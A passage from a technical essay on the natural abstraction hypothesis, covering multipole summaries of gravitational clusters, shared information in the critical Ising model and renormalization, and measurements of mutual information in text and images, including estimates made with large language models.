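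The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a rough approximation, and adding more made little difference until there were enough to reach the next step. After about 120 components, only numerical error remained, so about 120 numbers, instead of 1,500 coordinates, are enough to describe the effect of small movements.

Wentworth ran only one separation, but a standard expansion shows how the dimension changes with distance. Suppose a cluster with total mass M lies within a radius a of its centre. At distance r from the centre, the potential is a sum of terms of increasing order:

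- The term of order 0 depends on the total mass and falls as 1/r.
- The terms of order 1 depend on three numbers that describe the position of the centre of mass, and fall as 1/r².
- The terms of order 2 depend on five numbers that describe the cluster's shape, and fall as 1/r³.

In general, order l adds 2l + 1 numbers, and its terms fall as 1/r^(l+1). Keeping all orders up to p therefore takes (p + 1)² numbers. The terms we leave out are no larger than those of a geometric series, which gives a limit on the error in the potential (with the gravitational constant set to one):

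error ≤ M/(r − a) × (a/r)^(p+1).

The fast multipole method, an algorithm for calculating the forces between many particles, uses this expansion to replace a distant group of particles with a short list of numbers. The table shows how many numbers are enough for two levels of accuracy, measured relative to the potential M/r of a single mass at the centre.

| Distance from the centre | Numbers for an error of at most 1% | Numbers for an error of at most one in a million |
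|---|---|---|
| 2a | 64 | 441 |
| 3a | 25 | 169 |
| 6a | 9 | 64 |
| 20a | 4 | 25 |
| 200a | 1 | 9 |

These figures do not depend on the number of particles, so a cluster of 10²² particles needs no more numbers than a cluster of 500. This proves that an influence with power-law decay can have a short summary, with an explicit error, at a moderate distance. No term decays exponentially. The summary is short because the terms decay with different powers, as in the example with unequal channels.

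The expansion probably also explains Wentworth's staircase. The nearest point of his second cube is exactly 3a from the centre of the first, where a is the distance from that centre to a corner. Moving the particles does not change their total mass, so the steps should begin with the three components of order 1, followed by five of order 2, seven of order 3 and so on. Orders 1 to 10 have 120 components in total, and his run reached numerical error at about that number. Wentworth notes that the fast multipole method may not use the smallest possible summary for a given precision, so its counts are upper limits on the number needed.

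Other influences that fall as 1/distance need far longer summaries. A light source of radius a can emit roughly (2πa/λ)² independent wave patterns at wavelength λ, and far from the source all of them weaken as 1/r. For green light and a radius of one metre, that is more than 10¹⁴ patterns. Describing the light that reaches a complete shell of detectors around the source would take that many numbers at any distance, as with the equal power-law channels. A telescope of fixed size covers a smaller part of the shell as it moves away, so it can distinguish fewer patterns. The dimension of a summary can therefore depend on the size of the observer as well as on the distance.

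The particle test measures how strongly the potentials respond to each small movement of the particles. Converting this sensitivity into bits of mutual information would require probabilities for the particles' positions and a level of measurement noise. Wentworth expects the method to fail for chaotic systems, where tiny changes grow until derivatives are no longer useful. He thinks this is a serious limitation, because chaos is probably why many real systems, such as gases, have simple summaries.

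The method also needs variables that change smoothly, so it cannot handle the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried other ways to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life. In 2022, Wentworth reported that this basically did not work, whereas a calculation of local abstractions in an image-generating neural network had worked quite well. He had not written up either experiment at the time, and he did not say in his brief report whether the Game of Life lacked small summaries or the calculation failed to find them.

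## Shared information in physical systems at a critical point

Wentworth's test with clusters of particles counts the numbers in a summary but not the bits. The Ising model allows estimates of both, and in two dimensions much of it has an exact solution. Each site of a square grid holds a spin of +1 or −1. A neighbouring pair adds −1 to the energy if its spins agree and +1 if they differ, so low temperatures favour agreement. The critical temperature is

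T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27.

Below T_c, most spins in the grid point the same way, as in a magnet. At T_c and above, neither direction has a lasting majority.

### From a central patch to distant rings

Suppose we surround a patch of an infinite grid of spins with larger and larger square rings. Spins interact only with their neighbours, so every ring is a Markov blanket and the telephone theorem applies. The temperature determines how information about the patch fades.

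Above T_c, the correlation between sites falls exponentially with distance. The correlation length is about 6 sites when the temperature is 10% above critical and about 57 sites when it is 1% above. Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, describes this length as the smallest scale at which the system no longer looks critical. A 10-by-10 window of the magnet at 1% above critical would therefore be hard to tell from one at T_c.

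At T_c, the correlation length is infinite. The correlation between two spins a distance r apart is about 0.70 × r^(−1/4), so their mutual information falls roughly as r^(−1/2).

Below T_c, any two spins share some information, no matter how far apart they are. With no external magnetic field, the majority of spins is equally likely to point up or down, and the standard description is an equal mixture of the two cases. At 10% below T_c, about 95% of the spins agree with the majority, so each spin gives information about the majority and therefore about every other spin.

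The table gives the mutual information between two spins in bits.

| Distance | 10% above T_c | At T_c | 10% below T_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.036 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.011 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 0.0004 | 0.54 |

A whole ring carries more information about the central spin than any single spin in the ring. At T_c, the average spin of a ring of radius r is typically about r^(−1/8) in size, and its covariance with the central spin is about r^(−1/4). The correlation between the two is therefore about r^(−1/8), and the information falls only as r^(−1/4), so the radius has to grow 16-fold for the information to halve. No function of the ring can do much better, because even a ring with every spin pointing up raises the average of the central spin to only about r^(−1/8).

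*The Ising model* (Külske, 2025) reviews the theorem that every possible state of the infinite two-dimensional grid is a mixture of just two states. Within either of them, any quantity that depends only on arbitrarily distant spins has a fixed value. Below T_c, one state has an up majority and the other has a down majority, so the only information about the patch that survives at infinite distance is the direction of the majority, which is at most one bit. At T_c and above, the two states are identical and no information survives.

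The infinite-distance summary in the telephone theorem is therefore empty both for a magnet at its critical temperature, T_c, and for one so hot that its spins are independent. But at T_c every finite ring carries information about the patch, and we have to look at finite distances to find out whether that information has a short summary.

### Scaling dimensions

Local quantities in a critical system, which physicists call operators, each have a scaling dimension Δ. If we average such a quantity over a region of width R, the average typically has a size of about R^(−Δ). The covariance between its values at two points a distance r apart is about r^(−2Δ). For two regions of width R at a much larger distance r, dividing the covariance by the typical sizes gives

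correlation ≈ (R/r)^(2Δ).

Quantities with a small scaling dimension therefore dominate at a distance. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the spin has the smallest dimension, 1/8. The energy, which measures how often neighbours agree, is next with a dimension of 1. The slope of the spin across the region has a dimension of 9/8 in each of the two directions.

The table lists estimates of what each quantity contributes. The estimates assume the unknown constants equal one and use the formula for Gaussian channels to convert correlations into bits, so they show only rough sizes.

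| Quantity | Δ | Correlation at r = 10R | Bits at 10R | Correlation at r = 100R | Bits at 100R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spin | 1/8 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Average energy | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00007 | 0.0001 | 0.000000007 |
| Slope of the spin, each direction | 9/8 | 0.006 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000007 |

When the regions are separated by ten times their width, one number captures more than 99.9% of the information they share. This conclusion does not depend much on the constants, since an energy correlation ten times as large would still contribute only about 0.007 bits. The critical Ising model therefore has both slow correlation decay and a short summary because, as in the gravitational expansion, its channels decay with different powers of distance.

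The estimate depends only on the ratio r/R. Two 100-by-100 patches of spins that are 1,000 sites apart share roughly a quarter of a bit, and so do patches a thousand times as wide and a thousand times as far apart. By contrast, the two-point values for the smaller patches add up to more than a million bits.

By these estimates, the number of quantities worth keeping has a plateau under a power law, even though the shared information does not. If we allow an error of 0.01 bits, one number is enough at distances from about 4 to about 5,000 region widths, and beyond that none is needed.

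The renormalization group is a method for studying how a system looks at increasingly coarse scales. In this method, an operator is called relevant if its scaling dimension is less than the dimension of space. A small uniform perturbation of a relevant operator has a growing effect at coarser scales. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the spin and the energy are relevant. A magnetic field perturbs the spin, and a change in temperature perturbs the energy.

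Many materials with different atoms behave alike near their critical points. Külske notes that experiments on real magnets in the 1970s supported the conjecture that critical exponents depend on only a few general properties, such as the dimension of space. This is some evidence from outside the programme for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the same few large-scale quantities matter in systems whose details differ.

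### Finding the relevant operators by compression

The estimates above start from a list of operators that physicists already knew. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed that solving a compression problem yields the same operators without using the list.

They considered a critical system on a long cylinder. One section of the cylinder, V, is the region to summarise. Next to it is a buffer, and the environment E lies beyond the buffer. The task is to find a summary H of V that minimises

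I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalizes keeping information about V, and the second rewards keeping information about the environment. The number β sets their relative weight. This is the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while preserving its information about something else.

When β is small, the best summary is empty. As β increases, it reaches a threshold at which one feature becomes worth keeping, and further features enter one at a time at higher thresholds. Gordon and colleagues proved that for a long buffer, the first feature depends on V only through the operator with the lowest scaling dimension. In the Ising model, this is the total spin along the edge of V that faces the buffer. The first threshold is approximately

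1/β = exp(−4πΔ L_B/L),

where L_B is the length of the buffer and L is the circumference of the cylinder. When the two are equal, the formula gives 0.21 for the spin. Near the threshold, each bit that the summary keeps about V therefore yields about 0.21 bits about the environment. An operator with a dimension of 1 would yield only about 0.0000035.

The exponential in this formula is consistent with power-law decay in the plane at T_c. On a cylinder, correlations fall exponentially along the length even at T_c, but the correlation length is proportional to the circumference. A standard change of coordinates turns the cylinder into a plane and distance along it into the logarithm of a radius, which turns the exponential into a power law.

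The derivation assumes short-range interactions and a single most relevant operator. Gordon and colleagues also solved the compression problem numerically for the critical Ising model on a cylinder, and the threshold and the best summary closely matched their predictions. The cylinder was only three sites around, so the calculation checks the algebra more than it tests the predictions on a realistic system. For larger systems, they developed an algorithm that trains neural networks to find the most informative summary with a fixed number of possible values. They report that the algorithm extracts the relevant quantities from much larger inputs and can also identify phase transitions.

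*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018), an earlier paper from the same group, proposed that the best way to coarse-grain a block is to keep as much information as possible about its surroundings. It also found that limiting the number or type of coarse variables can make it impossible to keep all the relevant information. One number per block is therefore enough only when the system has one dominant operator.

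### Regions that touch

If two regions touch, r is no larger than R and every power of R/r is close to one. Many operators then contribute, so the scaling estimate fails. The area law still limits the total shared information, and numerical work gives the actual amounts.

Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, calculated how much information the two halves of a long Ising cylinder share. They found a maximum above the critical temperature T_c, although they had expected it at T_c, where correlations reach furthest. Lau and Grassberger (2012) confirmed this in *Information theoretic aspects of the two-dimensional Ising model* with more precise calculations on narrower cylinders. They estimated a peak of 0.134 bits per boundary site, at a temperature about 6% above T_c. Their figures give about 0.10 bits per site at T_c, but the rate at which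 the shared information changes with temperature diverges there.

Slower correlation decay therefore need not mean more shared information, even in an ordinary physical model. Cooling the magnet towards T_c makes correlations reach further, but it also lowers the spins' entropy, which limits how much information they can share. At zero temperature, where all the spins are aligned, the two halves share exactly one bit in total.

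Lau and Grassberger found a different pattern when they considered only a single ring of spins around the cylinder. At T_c, the information shared by the ring's two halves grows with the logarithm of the ring's length, by about 0.12 bits for each doubling. The halves share about 0.9 bits in a ring of 28 spins, and the same formula gives about 2.7 bits for a ring of a million. The one-dimensional area law does not apply because the spins in the ring also influence one another through the rest of the grid.

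Critical quantum chains behave in the same way. If we measure every site of such a chain in its lowest-energy state, we get a random string of results. Alcaraz and Rajabpour (2013), in *Universal behavior of the Shannon mutual information of critical quantum chains*, studied the information shared by a segment of ℓ sites and the rest of a closed chain of L sites. They proposed that, measured in nats, it is

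(c/4) ln[(L/π) sin(πℓ/L)] + a constant.

Here c is the central charge, a number that helps identify the theory describing the chain at long distances. It is 1/2 for the quantum Ising chain. They derived the formula for a chain of coupled oscillators and found that it agreed well with several other models, with chains of up to 30 sites.

More precise calculations confirmed the logarithm but contradicted the general rule for its coefficient. Stéphan (2014), in *Shannon and Rényi mutual information in quantum critical spin chains*, used larger systems and found that the Ising chain has 0.4801629 in place of c, which is close to 1/2 but clearly different. This corresponds to 0.12 bits per doubling, the same rate Lau and Grassberger found for the ring of classical spins and about a quarter of the rate for a process with one unknown parameter. If written language resembled a critical chain in its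 block information as well as in its power-law correlations, two halves of a text would share very little information.

Stéphan, Inglis and colleagues (2013), in *Geometric mutual information at classical critical points*, split the information shared between whole regions of a classical two-dimensional system into a part proportional to the length of the boundary and a part that depends on the regions' shapes. The second part includes a logarithm of the regions' size when they have sharp corners. Simulations of the Ising model on grids up to 48 sites wide gave a central charge of 0.49, close to the theoretical value of 1/2.

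These results are for Rényi mutual information, a variant that gives more weight to the most probable configurations. The derivation does not cover ordinary mutual information, so the results are only indirect evidence about the number of bits in a summary. But they suggest that long-range correlations at a critical point can add a correction to the boundary term without making the shared information grow in proportion to volume.

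### Critical systems that need longer summaries

A critical system can have many operators with the same small dimension. The simplest example is a stack of 1,000 non-interacting critical Ising grids. Two distant regions of the stack have 1,000 spin channels, one for each grid, all decaying at the same rate. When the regions are separated by ten times their width, they share roughly 270 bits, and an accurate summary needs about 1,000 numbers. A single grid therefore has a short summary because it has few operators with small dimensions, not because its correlations decay as a power law.

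The amount of shared information also depends on the shape of the network. Külske describes the Ising model on an infinite tree, which at very low temperature is a mixture of uncountably many states instead of two. As the central patch grows, the information that remains at infinite distance grows without limit, whereas on the square grid it never exceeds one bit. One reason is that the boundary of a region in a tree is about as large as the region itself, so the surroundings can hold far more information about the interior.

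Disorder can change both how fast correlations decay and how much information distant regions share. In a spin glass, random interactions make some pairs of spins favour agreement and others favour disagreement. Physicists expect these systems to have many irregular states at low temperature in high enough dimensions, and the average spin of a region would not distinguish them. In two dimensions, a random magnetic field at each site removes the phase transition, and the influence of a distant boundary on the central spin falls exponentially with distance at every temperature. Gordon and colleagues leave disordered systems to future work, so their result does not show that compression would find a short summary in a spin glass.

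### Summaries without a preferred scale

A magnet at its critical point may seem a poor example of natural abstraction, even when its summaries are short. It contains clusters of aligned spins of every size, and there is no distance at which the fine detail is gone but the rest is intact. Nothing in the magnet marks a particular patch as an object the way an edge marks a gear.

The reply comes from a 1966 argument by the physicist Leo Kadanoff, which Duminil-Copin recounts. Kadanoff replaced each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin that points the same way as the block's majority. At the critical point, the coarser grid should look statistically like the original, so we can repeat the step as often as we like and still need only one variable per block at every scale.

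The reply answers the objection about screening if we measure distance relative to the size of the patch. Someone several patch widths away loses nearly all information about the patch except its average spin, whether the patch is 10 sites wide or 10 million. Summaries for longer distances can also be computed from those for shorter distances. An observer who moves ten times as far away can replace the averages of 100 neighbouring patches with their overall average.

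Even on this reply, the choice of object depends partly on the observer. The system determines which function of a patch to keep, but the observer's distance determines how large the patch should be. Two observers at very different distances would agree that average spin is the right kind of quantity, but they would average over patches of different sizes. This supports the size claim at each distance, but gives less support to the idea that all observers will settle on the same objects.

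Treating the blocks as a new, simpler magnet also raises a mathematical difficulty. Külske warns that nobody has rigorously justified the original form of the renormalization argument, and that coarse-graining tends to create very long-range interactions. Similarly, ignoring the rest of the grid links distant parts of the ring of spins around the cylinder. A block's average can therefore be an excellent summary for a distant observer even if the rules connecting all the averages are complicated.

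## Measurements of shared information in text and images

Physicists know how the spins in an Ising magnet interact, so they can calculate how much information two regions share. Nobody has written down such rules for text or photographs, so researchers have to estimate the shared information from samples. The estimate is easiest for pairs of single symbols, because even a modest collection of text contains millions of them. It is much harder for blocks of a thousand words, because almost no block of that length occurs twice.

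### Pairs of symbols

In *Critical Behavior in Physics and Probabilistic Formal Languages*, Lin and Tegmark (2017) measured two-point mutual information in Wikipedia, other English and French text, a partita by Bach and human DNA. In every case it fell roughly as a power of the distance. They also proved that a large class of text generators, probabilistic regular grammars, cannot produce power-law decay. Such a grammar is a machine with finitely many internal states that generates each symbol and moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Information about one symbol can reach a distant symbol only through all the states in between, so the mutual information decays exponentially, as in the chain of coin copies.

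Context-free grammars can produce correlations between words that decay as a power law. Their rules replace one symbol with several, such as a sentence with a subject and a predicate, and then expand each of those in turn. The result is a tree, so the correlations can decay as they do in the hidden tree among the constructed examples.

The proof about regular grammars concerns how correlations decay as distance grows without limit. Over any finite range, a machine with enough states can approximate a power law by combining exponentials with different correlation lengths. A measured curve therefore cannot rule out regular grammars by itself, although it can show that a small grammar would fit badly.

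In *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models*, Shen (2019) found several kinds of decay in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Up to about 10 characters, which is mostly within single words, the mutual information fell exponentially. Between about 50 and 1,000 characters, it fell as distance to the power −0.3. With this exponent, a tenfold increase in distance halves the information, so it falls by a factor of only 2.5 over the whole range, which is a small change from which to identify a power law.

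Shen found the power law in the training part of WikiText-2 but not in the validation part, where the mutual information was much larger. Shen attributes this to differences between the two sets of articles, and found similar differences in another standard data set. The validation part is also about a tenth as large, and small samples inflate estimates of mutual information.

### How small samples flatten the curve

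Suppose two symbols are completely independent. In a finite sample, some pairs will still occur a little more often than they should and others a little less, and the formula for mutual information counts these accidents as dependence. With M equally common symbols and N observed pairs, the average error is about

(M − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits,

provided that each possible pair occurs several times. For 100 symbols and a million pairs, this is 0.0071 bits. The error is nearly the same at every distance, so it matters most where the true information is small. The table shows its effect on an invented power law, 0.1 bits divided by the distance.

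| Distance | True information (bits) | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0072 |

Beyond a distance of about 100, the estimate levels off at a false plateau. On a log-log plot, a straight line between the estimates at distances 10 and 1,000 gives an exponent of −0.19 instead of −1. The bias therefore makes correlations seem to decay much more slowly than they do.

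Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, argued that this problem undermines the evidence for power laws. They reproduced Lin and Tegmark's curve for Wikipedia, but noted that the file includes the pages' markup and is more strictly grammatical than ordinary prose. In the complete works of Shakespeare and in articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, each more than four million characters long, the shared information fell exponentially and almost reached a plateau after about 10 characters. They attributed the plateau to rare pairs. The curve flattened almost immediately with Chinese characters, which are far more numerous than letters, and after two or three points with whole words.

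Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii also measured the intervals between rare words to test whether long intervals tend to occur near other long intervals. The correlation between these intervals decayed as a power law up to a distance of about 1,000 in Shakespeare and about 100 in the newspaper. So there is good evidence of slow decay in ordinary text, but the two-point mutual information of characters is a poor way to measure it.

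Later studies tried to remove the bias. Chen and colleagues used an entropy estimator with a smaller bias and then fitted the curve

I(d) = A d^(−α) + C,

where d is the distance. They treated C as leftover bias and subtracted it. The remaining points lay on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales, up to a distance of 256 tokens for Wikipedia, which has few long articles. They argue that a correction with only one adjustable constant would not fit so well by accident, and the constant is tiny compared with the entropies involved. But the method assumes a power law in order to find C, so the straight line is weak evidence that the decay really is one.

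*Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* avoids that assumption. It keeps the first symbol of every pair and shuffles the second symbols, which destroys any real dependence but preserves the frequency of each symbol. The mutual information after shuffling estimates the bias. With this correction, the information in news articles and in questions and answers from the web fell steeply at short distances and then more slowly, but stayed positive up to 60 characters, the longest distance measured.

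Shuffling does not remove a real plateau. If half the documents in a collection use one of two symbols 60% of the time and the other half use it 40% of the time, any two symbols in the same document share about 0.001 bits, however far apart they are. A corpus that mixes languages, topics or authors can have such a plateau. The plateau reflects a few hidden facts about the document as a whole, which may fit into a very short summary.

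### Hilberg's conjecture

Measurements of whole blocks go back to Claude Shannon's experiments around 1950, in which people guessed the next letter of a text. Shannon used their guesses to estimate its conditional entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the next character once the preceding ones are known. He thought that it stopped falling after about 100 characters of context. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg questioned this interpretation and proposed that the entropy of a text of length L grows only as a power of L:

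H(L) = A L^β, with β less than one.

If so, the entropy per character approaches zero, and a reader with enough context could predict the next character almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues report that Hilberg found β to be about 0.5, using limited data on sequences of up to 100 characters.

Most later work uses a weaker version, called the relaxed Hilberg conjecture, which allows each character to add some new randomness:

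H(L) = hL + A L^β.

The information shared by the two halves of a text is twice the entropy of one half minus the entropy of the whole. The term hL cancels, which leaves

I(L) = A(2^(1−β) − 1) L^β.

Block information therefore grows with the same exponent in both versions. A thousandfold increase in text length multiplies the shared information by 32 if the exponent β is 0.5 and by about 700 if β is 0.95.

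*Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011) describes one way such growth could arise. The shared information grows as a power law if texts describe an endlessly complicated world and keep returning to the same facts about it, because longer blocks then have more facts in common. Dębowski also proves that if words are defined as strings that recur often enough, this growth implies a similar power law for the number of distinct words. Real vocabularies do grow roughly this way, and Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii found an exponent of 0.77 in Shakespeare. The theorem does not establish the converse, so vocabulary growth is consistent with the conjecture but does not prove it.

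### Compression and learned estimators

A compression program gives a simple estimate of block information. We compress the two halves of a text separately, add the compressed sizes, and subtract the compressed size of the whole text. The difference comes from patterns that occur in both halves. In a 2015 study, Dębowski applied this method to texts of up to millions of tokens and estimated the exponent at about 0.95.

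Chen and colleagues think this figure is too high, because part of the saving comes from the compression program's own inefficiency. For example, two series of throws of a loaded die share no information if we already know the die's odds. But a program that starts without knowing the odds has to learn them from each file, so it saves a few dozen bits by compressing two million throws as one file instead of as two files of one million.

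A compression program also starts without any knowledge of English, so it learns spelling and common words from the first half of a text and saves space in the second. A fluent reader already knows these patterns, so for that reader they are not information that one half gives about the other. An estimate of shared information depends on how much background knowledge we assume. Concepts that summarise a particular book have to capture what its halves share beyond English.

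Lu and colleagues tried two estimators that learn from examples, using text from WikiText-2. They represented each word by a list of 50 numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. One estimator compares the distances between neighbouring samples. The other trains a neural network to tell real pairs of passages from mismatched ones. Both gave nearly identical results, and the shared information grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. In a later version of the paper, the exponent for this growth is 0.82 for texts of up to 200 words, with the shorter part making up at most a fifth of the text.

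The methods agreed with each other, but Chen and colleagues noticed that the estimates could not all be accurate. The first 50 words of a passage appeared to share more information with the next 50 words than with the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 words include the next 50. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to the large number of dimensions, which grows with the length of the passage. The error affects the comparison between lengths that produces the exponent, so the figure of 0.82 deserves little confidence by itself.

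### Estimates from a large language model

Chen and colleagues used LLaMA 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta that had already learned the statistics of text, so they did not have to estimate those statistics from a small sample. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. The negative logarithm of that probability is the passage's code length, the number of bits needed to encode it using the model. The researchers applied the model to books published before 1919 and to Wikipedia.

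The direct estimator takes the number of bits a model needs to encode the second half alone and subtracts the number it needs after reading the first half. Suppose a perfect model would need 6,000 bits for the second half alone and 5,000 after reading the first half, so the halves share 1,000 bits. A real model needs extra bits in both cases. If it needs 200 extra in the first case and 400 in the second, the estimate is 6,200 − 5,400 = 800 bits.

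The second estimator, vCLUB, compares the code length of the real second half with that of a second half from another text, both given the same first half. It doesn't need the model's code length for the second half alone. For a perfect model, the difference is an upper bound on the shared information, because a mismatched second half has a longer code length after the first half than it would without any context.

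Chen and colleagues give two reasons why the exponent from the direct estimator is probably too low:

- **Short texts:** the model learned from documents with a marker at the beginning, but the second half of a text usually starts in the middle of a sentence. Its first few tokens therefore seem more surprising than they should, which inflates the estimate. Chen and colleagues corrected the first two tokens with simple counts of token pairs. The correction mattered only for short texts.
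- **Long texts:** using everything in a long first half is harder than modelling the second half alone. The model therefore wastes more bits when it has read the first half, as in the example above, and the estimate is too low.

An estimate that is too high for short texts and too low for long ones grows too slowly with text length. Chen and colleagues expect vCLUB to have the same problem, and it gave even lower exponents.

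Results from other models support this argument. A smaller LLaMA model and DeepSeek V3 Base both gave lower estimates for long texts, as we would expect if they used distant context less well. Both sets of estimates still looked more like a power law than a logarithm. Memorisation could instead make estimates too high, because LLaMA's training data probably included many of the same books and articles. If the first half of a passage lets the model recall the second half word for word, the estimate includes information that no reader could have worked out from the first half.

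For uneven cuts, the fitted exponents range from about 0.6 to 0.83, and results for equal halves are consistent with these. The fitted curves give about 700 bits of shared information for texts of 1,000 tokens and about 2,000 bits for texts of 4,000 tokens. The table compares the four studies.

| Study | Method | Range | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilberg (1990) | Entropy estimates for short sequences | Up to 100 characters | About 0.5 |
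| Dębowski (2015) | Compression | Up to millions of tokens | About 0.95, probably too high |
| Lu and colleagues | Estimators trained on WikiText-2 | Up to 200 words | 0.82, with a known bias |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA 3.1 405B | Thousands of tokens | 0.6 to 0.83, probably too low |

The studies report different exponents, but in all of them shared information grows much faster than logarithmically. The LLaMA measurements are the most convincing, because the model predicts English well and the texts span a wide range of lengths, but they cover only English. All the exponents are below one, so the shared information per token falls as texts get longer, from about 0.7 bits at 1,000 tokens to 0.5 at 4,000.

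### Entropy and the length of the context

Conditional entropy offers another route to the same quantity. Let h(k) be the entropy of the next token when the reader knows the k tokens before it. Adding up the entropies of successive tokens gives the entropy of a block, so two adjacent blocks of N tokens share

I = [h(0) − h(N)] + [h(1) − h(N+1)] + … + [h(N−1) − h(2N−1)].

If h(k) approaches its final value as k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the shared information grows as N^(1−γ). An exponent β of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a γ of 0.2. In that case, h(k) converges slowly, and a context ten times as long removes only 37% of the remaining excess entropy.

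In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used language models to extend Shannon's experiment. In many of their sources, the code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, a hundred times the length at which Shannon saw a plateau. As the context lengthened, the models also became nearly certain about a larger share of the characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek conclude that characters interact directly across these distances.

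Hidden parameters could also explain a long decline. A process with D unknown parameters has an excess entropy of about D/(2k ln 2) bits after k observations. With 1,000 parameters, this is 0.07 bits per character after 10,000 characters, even though the shared information eventually grows only logarithmically. A curve that is still falling at 10,000 characters is therefore evidence against a handful of hidden parameters, but a thousand could produce it.

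*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops an explanation of this kind. In its theory, the text follows a random grammar that the reader does not know at first, and the entropy falls slowly because more text reveals more of the grammar. The theory fits most of the measured code lengths very well. But in measurements with Qwen and Llama models, the code length falls faster than a power law at first and keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the theory's predicted curve has begun to level off. The choice of language model therefore affects the shape of the curve, not just its height.

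Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, assume that conditional entropy falls as a power law towards a final value, and use this to predict how language models improve with more training data. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the growth seen so far may be a feature of finite texts and not continue for ever. For a summary of a chapter or a book, the behaviour at those lengths matters more than the limit for infinitely long text.

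### Why text differs from a critical chain

The two-point curves of text resemble those of physical systems at a critical point. In *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?*, the curves for language looked more like those of arrays of atoms close to a critical point than those of arrays far from it. The arrays had only six atoms on each side, and the paper warns against reading the similarity as a shared mechanism. Lin and Tegmark had earlier compared text to critical systems. If the resemblance also held for blocks of text, the two halves of a text would share very little information.

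The block measurements contradict this. In the ring of critical Ising spins from the last section, the two halves share about 1.8 bits when the ring has 4,000 spins, and each doubling of the ring's length adds 0.12 bits. The two halves of a 4,000-token text share about 2,000 bits, and each doubling of the text's length multiplies this by at least 1.5. A token can hold more information than a spin, but that does not explain the difference. Even with 16 such rings side by side, which hold 16 bits at each position, the two halves would share only 28 bits. Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both conclude that text and critical chains belong to different classes, despite their similar two-point curves.

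We could not have predicted the block result from the two-point curve. If we add up Shen's power law over all pairs of characters on opposite sides of a cut, the total grows as L^1.7. The information the two blocks actually share cannot grow faster than L, because the entropy of a block of L characters is at most proportional to L. Most of the total must therefore be the same information counted more than once, and the curve does not show how much is left after removing the repeats.

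The measurements are also evidence against the hidden tree as a full explanation of language. In a binary tree with 4,096 leaves, at most 12 nodes separate the two sides of any cut. Even if each node held one of 65,536 labels, the sides could share at most 12 × 16 = 192 bits, about a tenth of the amount measured in text of that length. Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the growth rate, since the information shared in a tree grows only logarithmically with text length. Grammar may still explain much of the decay in two-point correlations, but the halves of a text also share names, events, arguments and style.

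Shen cites a classical result that helps explain why the area law does not keep shared information small in text. A one-dimensional system in equilibrium with only short-range interactions cannot have power-law correlations. For text to have them, distant words must influence one another directly or through something hidden, such as the author's plan. In either case, a few words around the cut do not form a Markov blanket, so they do not limit how much information the two sides share.

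### Images

Lu and colleagues measured how the information shared between two parts of an image changes with the parts' shape and size. In one test, they cut each image into a top and a bottom part. The boundary has the same length wherever the cut is, so an area law predicts a constant amount of shared information, except for cuts near the edges. In another test, they separated a central square of side L from its surroundings. An area law predicts that the shared information grows in proportion to L, while growth in proportion to the number of pixels would give L².

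The image measurements used three standard collections of small images. In MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, the shared information was close to an area law. It grew faster in Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, and in CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The area law fit less well as the images became more natural.

Earlier studies disagreed even about MNIST. Lu and colleagues mention one that found growth faster than an area law, one that found no clear pattern, and one that found an area law in a collection of small photographs but not in MNIST. The scaling is hard to measure partly because the images are so small, at 28 pixels wide in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 32 in CIFAR-10. The shared information also has to fall to zero when either region disappears, so the curve bends at both ends, leaving only a short range in between where growth as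 L can be distinguished from growth as L².

Lu and colleagues used several estimators, including a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text. Using several makes the image results more reliable than using one would, but the range of sizes is much too narrow to establish a growth law for images in general. An area law for shared information also would not prove that the pixels along the boundary are an adequate summary. In the lattice models, the boundary was an adequate summary because interactions were short-range, but a photograph of a horse can have matching colours or legs on opposite sides of a region.

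### Blocks with a gap between them

These block measurements are all of adjacent regions, while the natural abstraction argument is about regions far apart. The two-point curves cover large distances, but only for single symbols.

Suppose a text consists of a first block A, a middle part G and a last block B. Measurements on adjacent blocks give I(A;G) and I(A;GB), where GB is the middle and last parts taken together. Subtracting one from the other gives

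I(A;GB) − I(A;G) = I(A;B | G).

This is the information A provides about B when the middle is already known. The natural abstraction argument depends on I(A;B), which is not conditioned on the middle.

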